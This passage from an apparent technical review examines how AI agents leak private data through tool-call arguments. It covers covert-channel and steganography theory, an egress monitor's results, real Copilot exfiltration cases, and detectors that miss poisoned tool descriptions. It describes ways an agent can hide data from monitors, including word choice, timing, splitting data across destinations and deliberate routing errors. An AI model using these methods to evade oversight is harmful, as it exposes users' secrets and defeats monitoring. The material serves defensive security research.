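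Controls on outgoing requests are more promising because they don't depend on why the model made the request. Zhang and Pei recommend allowlists, limits on how much a retrieval tool can send, and inspection of its arguments. They also propose requiring special permission for an agent to access both stored user data and the network in one run. They did not test any of these measures. An allowlist would block the attacker's server unless the user had added it, which could well happen if the model's publisher presents that server as the assistant's reference library. OpenAI's public-address check would flag a request containing newly encoded user data, but someone running a downloaded model at home is unlikely to have a web index to check it against. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that agents are less exposed if they work only from offline documents or have strict limits on outgoing connections.

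## Data hidden in ordinary-looking text and metadata

Most of the attacks described so far copy private data into an argument as plain text, so anyone who reads the whole argument can recognise it. An agent can also hide data in an argument that looks ordinary. Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak for more than fifty years and have found ways to limit it, but rarely to eliminate it.

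### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong answers as evidence in a complaint, but if it secretly passes the data to its owner, there is generally no sign of the leak. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

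Some leaks on Lampson's list are simple, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can open, while others are subtle. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can influence its contents. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (one bit answers one yes-or-no question), but removing it completely is much harder. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can observe. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel because it is meant to carry information, and the load a "covert" channel because it is not.

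A tool-call argument resembles the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, which a program sends to its owner and can use to leak a customer's data. The tool's operator has to receive the argument, and an attacker who controls the agent can influence its contents. Lampson's solution was to let the customer, not the program, determine what goes into such a channel. Purchase orders work the same way, since the buyer calculates the price from the seller's published terms and the seller can refuse the order. If controlling the channel this way takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Current proposals for agents use both ideas, through fixed message formats and leakage budgets.

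### Hiding in content and signalling through metadata

Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, to include data hidden inside a legitimate message. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) distinguishes hiding data in a message's content from signalling through metadata, such as the timing, size or order of messages. Text can hide data in invisible characters, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, spacing, repeated punctuation, the order of fields in structured data, and the choice of words and grammar, among other places. Images and audio can hold far more hidden data because people don't notice small changes in them.

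Some of these carriers are much easier to remove than others. Software can find and delete an invisible character because it is a distinct symbol, but a choice between two synonyms leaves nothing to find, since an agent that was not leaking data could have used either word. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists channels that its design cannot completely eliminate, including the choice among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings and the choice of whether to make a call at all.

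A domain allowlist doesn't stop these leaks if the destination is permitted, and a secret scanner misses them because it looks for recognisable passwords and keys.

### What a detector can achieve

Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated its security as a statistical question. An observer sees a message and has to decide whether it is innocent or carries hidden data. Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent messages and P_S that of altered ones. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy, or divergence, between them:

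D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum is over all possible messages x. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that uses only the messages can do better than guessing.

The divergence also limits how accurate a detector can be. Let α be its false positive rate, the share of innocent messages it flags, and β its false negative rate, the share of altered messages it misses. Every detector satisfies

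α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P_C ‖ P_S)

For a detector that never flags an innocent message, this simplifies to β ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 0.1 bits, such a detector misses at least 93% of altered messages. A detector allowed to flag 1% of innocent messages can catch at most about 10% of the altered ones. This limit applies to every detection algorithm because it depends only on how similar the two kinds of message are.

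A detector can do better by examining many messages together. If the messages are independent, their divergences add up, so 100 messages with a divergence of 0.1 bits each have a total divergence of 10 bits. For a detector with no false positives, the lowest miss rate the limit allows is then about one in a thousand such batches.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of an honest agent's arguments, which depends on the model, the tool, the user and the task. This makes detection harder, but it also makes hiding harder because the attacker has to imitate the same unknown distribution. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* concludes that perfectly secure hiding will probably never exist for complex content such as digital media.

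### The trade-off between data rate and detection

An imperfect hiding method becomes easier to detect as it carries more data. For small changes, the divergence from ordinary messages grows roughly with the square of the amount hidden in each message. Hiding r bits in each of n messages therefore produces a total divergence of about c·n·r², where c is a constant that depends on the method. To keep this divergence from growing as n increases, the attacker has to reduce r in proportion to 1/√n, so the total amount hidden, n·r, grows only in proportion to √n.

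The amount of data a sender can hide at a given risk of detection grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) calls this the square root law of imperfect steganography and warns that a sender who exceeds the limit will almost certainly be detected in the long run. With four times as much cover material, for example, a sender can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). An agent that sends thousands of messages a day therefore gives an attacker more room in total, but less in each message.

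The law has exceptions, although the 2021 paper states that it holds for any method of hiding. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking such results "with a pinch of salt" because in some models the hidden data can grow in direct proportion to the number of messages. This happens when the hiding is perfectly secure, since no divergence accumulates. The law is a reason to monitor agents over long periods, but it doesn't guarantee that monitoring will eventually catch a leak.

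An October 2026 experiment in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues) shows how far detection can fall short. The sender, an agent running on the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident records and routed each incident to one of 16 destinations by writing a short message to a receiver. The records also contained administrative details that the receiver didn't need, and the sender tried to leak one bit of this extra information. The hidden bit was recoverable in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender.

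Pandey and colleagues scored detectors by the probability of ranking a leaking message as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. General-purpose detectors, which examined the messages' structure, characters and predictability, scored between 0.49 and 0.50. A detector designed for this method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. But it scored only 0.540 against another sender, which was built to preserve the normal distribution of messages and still leaked the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

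Pandey and colleagues also proved more generally that even a monitor given the exact distribution of messages usually can't determine how much they leak, because it isn't given the private record the sender had for each message. Two senders can produce the same messages equally often even if only one of them bases its messages on the private data.

### How much leakage to accept

If detection is unreliable, defenders can instead limit a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information. The US Defense Department set capacity thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its 1985 "Orange Book" on computer security. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to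 audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

These thresholds are too high to protect short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key leaks in 4 minutes and 16 seconds at one bit per second, and in about 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, raised the more basic objection that capacity is a long-run average. They described a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate, n / (2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel transmits a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units. They proposed also specifying what leakage of short messages the system's owner will tolerate, in terms of message length, transmission time and accuracy.

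The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that fail only when information leaks continuously at a high enough rate. A single diagnosis can leak in one bit, but copying a whole customer database takes a sustained leak, which a capacity limit can slow.

Reducing a covert channel's capacity can also interfere with legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database in which every user must approve an update, so one user can signal to another by vetoing it. Random vetoes disguise the signal but also block legitimate updates. With 15 users, an update needs about five attempts on average if each user vetoes 10% of the time, and about 211 if each vetoes 30% of the time.

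### Metere's egress monitor

Metere's monitor applies these ideas to an agent's outgoing messages. It is designed for an attacker who already controls what the agent tries to send and knows how the defence works, but hasn't compromised the host program. All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint that uses ten techniques, most of which run as stages in a fixed order. Each stage can pass, rewrite, delay or cancel a message.

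The monitor first normalises the text by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with standard ones and putting structured fields in a fixed order. This removes the easiest carriers of hidden data before later stages process the text.

Next, the monitor checks for known credentials and other sensitive values, and measures entropy, or how unpredictable the characters are. Encrypted or compressed data looks much more random than ordinary English. The monitor counts up to six hidden bits for each character in a block of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. It also flags messages that repeat an earlier one with only cosmetic changes.

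The monitor then standardizes spacing and punctuation, and it can rephrase the message in one of two ways. Fixed rules can replace synonyms, contractions, and active or passive sentences with one standard version, or a language model can reword the whole message, which also removes patterns that no list of rules covers. Using the model takes time and money, and the message may contain a prompt injection aimed at the model. If the model is unavailable, the message goes out without rewording, even though the monitor is otherwise designed to block a message when an active stage fails.

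Random delays make a timing signal less reliable but do not remove it. In Metere's test, rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages on a fixed schedule closed it. However, a fixed schedule would make users of an interactive agent wait longer for replies. *AgenticOS* similarly proposes sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to standard sizes.

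### A budget for each destination

The monitor gives each destination a budget of hidden bits, which refills at a steady rate. Each suspicious message uses some of the budget, and when none is left, the monitor delays or cancels further ones. Metere doesn't recommend a particular refill rate.

Suppose an administrator chooses 8 bits an hour, which is 45 times stricter than the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. If the budget starts empty, a 256-bit key takes

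256 bits ÷ 8 bits per hour = 32 hours

to leak. That may be long enough for someone to notice the attack or replace the key. But the result depends on how much unused budget can build up. If a destination can save a full day's allowance, 192 bits are available immediately and the remaining 64 take only 8 hours. An attacker who controls four permitted destinations, each starting with an empty budget, could also get the key in 8 hours by splitting it among them.

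The same budget protects some short secrets but not others. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits and would take two and a half hours to leak, by which time it has probably expired. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a particular disease, would leak in seven and a half minutes at most, so the budget does almost nothing to protect it.

A budget also works only if the monitor counts the hidden data against it. The monitor counts by estimating entropy, and hiding data in the choice between ordinary words doesn't make a message look random. Such a leak might therefore use little or none of the budget, although Metere argues that the budget limits even unknown encodings. Meanwhile, a legitimate identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits can contain 128 bits, which could use up 16 hours of budget. Metere deliberately overestimates, arguing that this is the safer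 error, and recommends that the entropy stage only record its findings until the administrator knows what normal traffic looks like.

### Results on fifteen encoders

Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide data, each paired with a program that tries to recover it. Metere measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, which is zero when the recovered bits reveal nothing about the hidden ones. The ten text and timing tests each had 20 trials per setting. By default, only the normalising and credential-blocking stages change or block messages, and the others only keep records.

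| Carrier | Capacity removed, default settings | Capacity removed, all stages active |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (two tests) | 100% | 100% |
| Text-direction controls | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Field order | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing | 0% | 100% |
| Repeated punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 blocks | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not applied | 100% |

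With all stages active, the monitor reduced fourteen of the fifteen encoders to zero, including four of the five that used images or audio. The exception hides data in the average brightness of a series of images. The monitor can't remove this channel without making the images useless, so it limits brightness to eight levels, or three bits per image. A 256-bit key would then need at least 86 images, before any budget applies.

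With its default settings, the monitor gives much less protection because four of the text channels stay fully open. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% under the defaults, but the nine default results in the paper average 55.6%. The 60.2% figure supposedly covers eleven channels, but the paper lists only ten. In one of the paper's examples, the normalising stage removes extra spaces, yet the spacing channel remained fully open with that stage active.

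Metere reports that the monitor flagged the open channels in every trial, but gives no false positive rate. The result is hard to interpret without one, because a monitor that flagged every message would get the same score.

The zeros apply only to the encoders that Metere tested. In Metere's image tests, one monitor setting completely defeated an attacker who hid data in the usual part of the image, but an attacker who knew about the defence recovered all the data by moving it slightly. Metere chose a stronger setting that stopped both, and acknowledges that the attacker could move the data again. The same could happen with text, because the fixed rephrasing rules remove only the word choices they cover and an attacker can look for others. Metere also reports no result for message length, despite including it among the carriers and describing side channels such as size as closed.

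Even with a perfect filter, the agent could leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, as Metere acknowledges. Over many tasks, it could leak up to one bit each time it has that choice, unless the host sends messages on a schedule that the agent can't influence.

Metere created both the attacks and the defence, and works for Enclawed, the company whose software contains the monitor. The tests covered outgoing messages and media, not tool calls. To protect tool-call arguments, a host would have to send them through the same stages. The text checkpoint doesn't inspect interactive elements or message metadata.

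### Arguments that must stay exact

Rephrasing a chat message usually does little harm, but many tool-call arguments stop working if anything in them changes. A synonym in a file name points to a different file or none at all. Extra or missing spaces can break Python code, and a database query has to use the database's own column names. Quotations also have to keep their exact wording.

Even the normalising stage can cause problems, although Metere describes it as lossless. Persian uses an invisible character to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on another, so removing these characters can change the text. Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones could corrupt a Russian customer's name, so that a search for it finds nothing. These problems are small for an agent that works only in English, but a multilingual company would need different rules for each language or field.

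When an argument must be exact, restricting what the agent may write is safer than rewriting it afterwards. *AgenticOS* recommends fixed formats, lists of permitted values or templates for highly sensitive work. A field with k permitted values can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit carries at most one bit and a choice among 16 destinations carries at most four.

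Pandey and colleagues tested this approach on their routing task. Software replaced each message with a standard form containing only the destination the receiver would have read from it. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but the wording could no longer carry hidden data. The sender could still signal by choosing a wrong destination, so the possible leak depends on how often it makes routing errors. For a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the correct destination, the leak is at most twice the error rate, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits per message in this test. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

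This works because the receiver needs only one of 16 answers. It would not work for an email or an open-ended search, which need free text. A host can still apply it to part of a call. When an agent books a flight, the host can take the airport codes and dates from fixed lists, fill in the passenger's details itself, and leave out any comments field. This resembles Lampson's purchase order, since the customer's side decides what the other party receives.

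Images and audio often have to stay exact too. Metere's monitor degrades them slightly by default but exempts files with a valid digital signature from an approved program, such as a chart generator. However, an attacker who takes over the approved program while it is running can make it sign files that contain hidden data.

### Hidden encodings in real products

Hidden encodings can work in commercial products. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how Johann Rehberger extracted sales figures and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot put the data into a link as invisible characters, and clicking the link sent the data out. Microsoft rated Rehberger's first report, in January 2024, as low severity because it covered only the invisible characters. Rehberger demonstrated the complete attack in February, and by July it no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain what it had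 changed.

SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes another demonstration, in which Omer Mayraz of Legit Security obtained access keys and details of unpatched security flaws through a series of image requests. GitHub allowed the chat window to load outside images only through addresses it had approved in advance. Each of Mayraz's requests used an approved address, but their sequence revealed the private text, so checking each request separately can miss this kind of leak. GitHub fixed the flaw in August 2025.

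Attackers have rarely needed steganography. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes an earlier flaw in the same product that let private data leak inside an ordinary image address. Several other chatbots had leaked data the same way. Invariant Labs' addition tool collected an SSH key in a plain text field, and postmark-mcp added a recipient to each email. None of the published thefts from real users covered so far depended on steganography.

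Plain text probably works well enough for exfiltration when nobody reads the tool-call arguments, though hidden encodings would be harder to notice. For most companies, it makes sense to block unapproved destinations and remove unnecessary free-text fields first, because this also stops plain-text leaks. Deleting invisible characters is an easy addition where the language doesn't need them. Rephrasing the text and sending it on a fixed schedule are much more burdensome, and are easiest to justify for an agent that handles secrets worth stealing a few bits at a time.

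## Detecting poisoned tools and leaking calls

Most known leaks through tool-call arguments are in plain text, so software may catch them. It can look for a poisoned description before anyone uses the tool, check each call before the host sends it, or search the records afterwards. An early check can prevent the leak entirely but has only the tool's text and code to examine, while a later one has more evidence but may come after the data has been sent.

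### Reading descriptions before installation

Jia and colleagues ran four detectors on 200 malicious tools produced by their ContextLeak attack and on 200 harmless ones. PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on examples of malicious prompts. DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while it processes the text, and treats a missing key as a sign that the text has overridden that instruction. PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with the security company, uses a reasoning model to judge whether the text is malicious. Ant Group's MCPScan, designed for MCP tools, uses a language model to label each tool description as malicious, suspect or safe.

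The four detectors flagged at most 2% of the harmless tools but missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones. Against tools that collect the user's request, PromptGuard did slightly worse than guessing, because it flagged 2% of the harmless tools and almost none of the malicious ones.

Jia and colleagues attribute the missed detections to the lack of an overt command in their tool descriptions. The descriptions read like plausible documentation for a tool that needs a lot of context, so a detector that looks for suspicious orders finds none. MCPScan can also analyse a tool's code, but the researchers used only the part that reads descriptions because their test tools had harmless placeholder code. With a real remote server, the user's scanner can't see the code that stores or forwards the arguments.

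A missing command can't fully explain why detectors miss poisoned descriptions. The descriptions in *Log-To-Leak* order the agent to make a logging call, yet DataSentinel flagged none of the 100 that Hu and colleagues tested. GPT-4o, used as an auditor, marked only 11% of the malicious descriptions as unsafe. With those removed, the attack still succeeded 55.38% of the time, compared with 62.64% without a defence.

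Another detector uses the internal activity of a Llama model to determine whether a text contains instructions. It caught 91 of the 100 malicious descriptions, but it also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones (85.53%). Legitimate descriptions often include instructions on when and how to use a tool, so a detector that looks for instructions will flag many of them too.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a directory lists 10,000 tools, 10 of them malicious. At the rates Hu and colleagues measured, the instruction detector would catch about 9 of the 10 and flag about 8,544 of the 9,990 harmless tools. Roughly one in 940 of its approximately 8,550 alarms would be correct.

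In general, the share of alarms that are right is

P = p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of tools that are malicious, t is the share of malicious tools that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. In this directory p is 0.001. Even a detector that caught every malicious tool would be right in only about 5% of its alarms if it flagged 2% of the harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be right, f could be no higher than about 0.1%.

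The published tests are too small to show that any detector is that precise. A detector that flags none of 200 harmless tools could still have a false positive rate as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 150 false alarms in the directory. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 harmless tools with no false alarms.

A company that vets twenty tools has less to worry about because someone can read every description, though that person might not spot a poisoned one.

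### Obvious wording and natural wording

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026) tested human readers and five detectors. Its malicious tools compete with legitimate ones to be selected. They don't specifically collect private data, but like tools that do, they need a description that persuades the agent without triggering a scanner. The table shows how often each detector flagged three kinds of malicious description.

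| Detector | Conspicuous warning tag | ToolHijacker, an older optimised attack | Optimised to read naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% | 2.12% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.25% | 8.51% | 4.25% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0% |

The scanners made for MCP detect one crude style of attack perfectly and almost nothing else. They are still worth running because some attackers are careless, but a clean result does very little to rule out a careful attacker.

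The human readers ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The harmless description had an average rank of 4.03 and the naturally worded malicious one 4.00, so readers could hardly tell them apart. The description with the conspicuous tag averaged 2.57.

The agent's own model also reads every description, and it may be the only safeguard. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) audited the code of twelve agent frameworks and found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any of them. In the paper's tests, which actually executed the tools, Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in only 8 of 530 cases and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But in the 2025 *MCPTox* tests, agents almost never refused. Even a model that refuses readily has to notice something wrong in the description, and ContextLeak's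 descriptions contain much less that looks wrong.

### Scanning code, and servers that change later

A scanner can also compare what a tool's code does with the tool's description. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) evaluated one such scanner, which produced two reports, both false. The scanner misread an ordinary use of an API key in one and attributed code to a tool that the server didn't offer in the other.

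The paper's scanner, SCAN-MCP, also examines how tools work in combination, and it found 19 confirmed vulnerabilities that involved a chain of tools. None of the 19 harmful effects appeared when the researchers ran only the last step of each chain, so a scanner that examines tools one at a time would have had trouble finding them. These vulnerabilities are flaws in code, though, and a tool's description can mislead an agent even when the code is sound.

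Another approach is to replace the tool author's description. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions a proposal called TRUSTDESC, which generates a new description from the tool's code. This would remove persuasive wording however natural it sounded, but it requires access to the code, which users of remote servers normally don't have. HiddenLayer's experiments suggest that TRUSTDESC would also have to replace the parameter names, since names alone were enough to draw out private context.

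A scan at installation would also miss a server that changes later, as Deadbugz did. For such servers, *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) proposes SHIELD, a runtime check that compares each tool result with the session so far. Its first two stages take milliseconds and use no language model, while the third makes one model call for each result that qualifies. SHIELD checks what the server returns, not what the agent sends, so it could easily miss a leak if the server then returns a normal result.

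### Inspecting the arguments

Checking a tool call's arguments works regardless of why the model included the data, but legitimate calls need context too. An email tool needs the message, a search tool needs the question, and a debugging tool may need a long error log containing file names and user names. A courier service needs a home address, but sending the same address to a weather service would be a leak. Jia and colleagues consider argument checks a potential defence, but warn that strict filtering could break ordinary tool use. They leave distinguishing leaks from necessary context to future work.

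Secret scanners and data loss prevention software avoid much of this problem by looking for recognisable items, such as access keys, card numbers and email addresses. Li and Xu ran three widely used products on 73 tool calls that contained private data. Presidio found an average of 4.70 private items per call, Google Cloud DLP 4.42 and AWS Comprehend 3.30. Li and Xu's own software, ToolMinimize, found 6.30, or 8.56 with an added component for recognising names. A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, and ToolMinimize raised an alarm in 4 of 20 harmless scenarios.

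The products miss information that is private only because of what it implies, such as the name of a cancer hospital. None of the three accounts for which tool will receive the data, so they can't treat the courier and the weather service differently.

Disguised data is another problem. Li and Xu tried ten ways of encoding private items, and ToolMinimize detected nine after they added a step that decodes base64. It missed the tenth, which spread an item over several fields, so a scanner has to examine the whole call to catch it. This small test used known encodings and did not include the subtler methods that hide data in the choice of ordinary words.

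### Planted markers

A marker string, or honeytoken, is a fake secret planted to reveal theft. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a system that puts fake credentials in the text the model sees and keeps the real ones in a separate store for the tools. No legitimate call needs a fake credential, so if one appears in outgoing text, something is almost certainly wrong. This makes markers a good fit where false alarms are the main problem.

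The system also monitors the model's internal activity before the model writes anything and keeps a running estimate of leakage over the conversation. However, the paper explicitly excludes credentials passed through structured tool-call arguments. A host could easily search those arguments for the same markers, but the paper gives no evidence of how well this would work.

A marker can only expose a leak that includes it. An agent that copied a whole conversation into an argument, as in ContextLeak, would probably copy any marker planted there. The logging call in *Log-To-Leak* targets four fields, so it would normally leave out a marker in the system prompt. An agent could also lose the marker by summarising or encoding the conversation.

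### Sending each tool only what it needs

A host can check whether a tool needs a given value for the task at hand, instead of checking whether the argument contains private data. Fu and Fu (2026) call this minimum-necessary disclosure in *ArguShield*, and they built software that enforces it between the model and the tool.

ArguShield splits a proposed tool call into its individual values. It determines where each value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should have it. It then applies fixed rules to release the value, hold it until the user confirms, or remove it. In a hotel booking, it releases the dates because the user supplied them for this purpose. A phone number from the user's stored profile may need confirmation, and a home address may have to be removed.

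Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Their main measure is how often the models silently sent out values they should have withheld.

| Tasks | Protection | Unauthorised silent release | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 84% | 97% |
| Standard | Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 75% |
| Standard | ArguShield | 9% | 97% |
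| High-risk | None | 76% | 97% |
| High-risk | Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 69% |
| High-risk | ArguShield | 6% | 97% |

*Averages over the four models. ArguShield's completion rates assume that the user approves every request for confirmation.*

With a privacy instruction, the agent leaked even less than with ArguShield but failed far more tasks, probably because the model withheld information that the tools needed. ArguShield largely avoided these extra failures, which is good evidence that judging values one by one works better than a general instruction to be careful.

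The results held up fairly well on tools and tasks that others had made. With tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, silent release fell from 84.2% to 3.1%, and the agent still completed every task. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, a benchmark for web agents, silent release fell from 74.6% to 12.8%, but something still leaked in one task in five.

The data that still gets through is mostly less sensitive. On standard tasks, ArguShield released 2% of the medical, financial and similar values that it should have held back, but 55% of the low-consequence ones, such as preferences, schedules and contextual details. Conversation histories contain many such values, and a server's operator could build a detailed profile from them.

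### Minimisation when the tool is hostile

Neither ArguShield nor ToolMinimize has been shown to work against a malicious tool. Fu and Fu study benign tools that receive too much data, and Li and Xu explicitly exclude prompt injection.

ToolMinimize gets part of its evidence about what a tool needs from the tool's own definition. Unless the definition has special annotations, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary. The tool's author decides which fields are required. Li and Xu anticipate some abuse, so their software marks a tool as suspicious if it declares every field necessary. However, a tool can leak data through just one unjustified field.

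ArguShield relies less on the definition because it also considers the user's intent and the recipient's identity. But it is more lenient with values the user typed in the current request, and ContextLeak's targets included the current request. In both systems, the host could keep its own reviewed list of what each tool needs, as *ToolFence* proposes for permissions. This takes work for every tool, but the attacker couldn't edit the list.

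Even with trustworthy tools, minimisation sometimes removes data that the tool needs. In 307 calls by three live models, ToolMinimize cut a weighted score of unnecessary private data by 81% to 92%. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were all map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed a necessary address. A tool can't give directions to a clinic, for example, without the destination, even though that detail is sensitive.

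Developers can look for some of these problems before they release an agent. *AgentRaft* (2026) presents a testing framework that maps how data can pass from one tool to another, runs the agent, and separates the data a receiving tool needs from the rest. In its example, an agent passes a whole payment record, including the card number and security code, to an email tool. This often happens because the first tool returns far more data than the task requires, which a developer can fix in that tool. Such testing can't cover a third-party server that changes its requests after release.

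### Checking the sequence of calls

Some attacks can be detected because they add a tool call. In *Log-To-Leak*, a request about a payment ends with a call to an unrelated logging tool, which looks odd whatever the arguments contain.

The IPIGuard defence checks an agent's actions against a graph of how its tool calls depend on one another. In Hu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, it lowered the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, to 60.47%. When the attack succeeded, the agent logged about 91% of the targeted fields correctly.

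Hu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it probably happens because the poisoned description is in the context from the start. If the agent reads it before working out which calls the task requires, the logging call can become part of the expected sequence. IPIGuard was designed for injections that arrive later, in a tool's results. A plan based only on the user's request and tool definitions the host has reviewed would not have this weakness.

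A sequence check also finds nothing unusual when the leak is in a call that the user wanted. In the ContextLeak tests, the malicious tool was usually the first and only one the agent called. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the agent sends the stolen summary in the call that checks the supplier's bank details, although its database query before that call was unusually broad.

### Asking a person

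Users often have context that filters lack, such as whether a courier is supposed to have their home address. Asking users to approve tool calls is therefore a sensible way to supply that context, provided they see the right information and have time to think about it.

Current interfaces often don't let users review each tool call in full. Zhang and Pei note that agent frameworks typically ask for permission to use a tool, not to send a particular request. A user who approves web search therefore approves every later query without seeing it. Many interfaces also shorten web addresses or summarise what a tool did, which hides data at the end of a long address. Invariant Labs exploited the same weakness in Cursor, whose approval dialog left out the stolen SSH key.

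Asking the user about individual values solves the visibility problem but can produce many questions. ArguShield referred about 20% of values to the user. At that rate, if a request takes 5 to 20 tool calls, as Li and Xu estimate, and each call has five values, the user would face 5 to 20 questions per request. Everyday work should need fewer, because Fu and Fu designed their tasks around private data, but even a few could cause warning fatigue.

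Many of the questions may be unnecessary. Fu and Fu compared three simulated users:

- One who approved everything completed 97.1% of the standard tasks.
- One who approved only the first value in question completed just as many, while releasing about 41% fewer of the values that ArguShield had asked about.
- One who refused everything still completed 92.9%.

This suggests that software could refuse by default and ask only when the task would otherwise fail. But no real people took part, and Fu and Fu acknowledge that users may misunderstand the requests. ArguShield's 9% also counts only values released without asking the user, so it leaves out any that a user sends out by approving every request.

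Microsoft recommends requiring approval for high-impact actions, such as accessing financial data, sharing outside the company and changing accounts. In the invoice scenario, the analyst's whole job involves financial data, so prompting only when a call carries far more data than usual would be more useful than prompting at every access.

### Audit trails

An alarm after the call can still limit the damage, even though it can't bring the data back. The company can replace a stolen key, warn the people affected and remove the tool before the next user makes the same request. Replacing a key makes the stolen copy useless, but a company can't do anything similar for a stolen medical history.

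To investigate a leak, a company needs to know where the leaked value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording what agents do. It recommends a record that links the agent's instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, stored memories and generated parameters, so that investigators can trace a value from source to destination. In the invoice scenario, a plain log would show that a summary went to the bank-detail checker, but a linked record would also show that the summary came from thirty invoices when the analyst had asked about one supplier.

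The survey separates what influenced an action from what justified it. A poisoned tool description influences the call, but nothing in the user's request justifies sending the extra data. An auditor can look for this missing justification without deciding whether the description sounds malicious.

Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that reveal tampering. This is a serious omission if the agent writes its own log, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control the log. The host should write the log instead, and Hu and colleagues add that it should preserve the order of calls.

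### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Microsoft's June 2026 guidance advises companies to establish how each agent normally behaves and to raise an alert when its behavior deviates. Its examples of warning signs are new endpoints (outside addresses the agent has not contacted before), expanded parameters and unusual query patterns.

Two of the three should appear in Microsoft's own invoice scenario. The call to the bank-detail checker gains an extra parameter, and the agent's query for thirty invoices is unusually broad. The new-endpoint alert would probably not fire, because the agent contacts only a server the company has already approved.

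Monitoring of this kind suits a rug pull, because the tool's earlier behaviour provides a baseline for comparison. If a tool asks for too much from its first day, the excess becomes part of that baseline. Microsoft's monitoring product can also connect these events only if someone has set up logging on the MCP server and forwarded the logs. Microsoft gives no detection or false alarm rates for any of this.

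Microsoft also suggests scanning descriptions for imperative language that doesn't belong in documentation, and inspecting call parameters with its data loss prevention software. Scanning for imperatives has the same weakness as the instruction detector that flagged 85.53% of harmless descriptions. Inspecting parameters should be good at stopping account numbers, but the bank-detail checker legitimately receives some of them.

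### Evidence from the operating system

Among the detectors published in late 2026, the best results come from those that use system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the system calls from 4,047 sessions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Some sessions contained attacks and some did not, and the researchers trained detectors to tell them apart after each session had ended.

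The ranking score here is the same kind that Pandey and colleagues used, and guessing scores 0.5 on it. The best detector, a small language model trained on system calls, scored 0.922 on attack families absent from its training data. The default rules of Falco, a common security monitor for Linux, scored 0.572.

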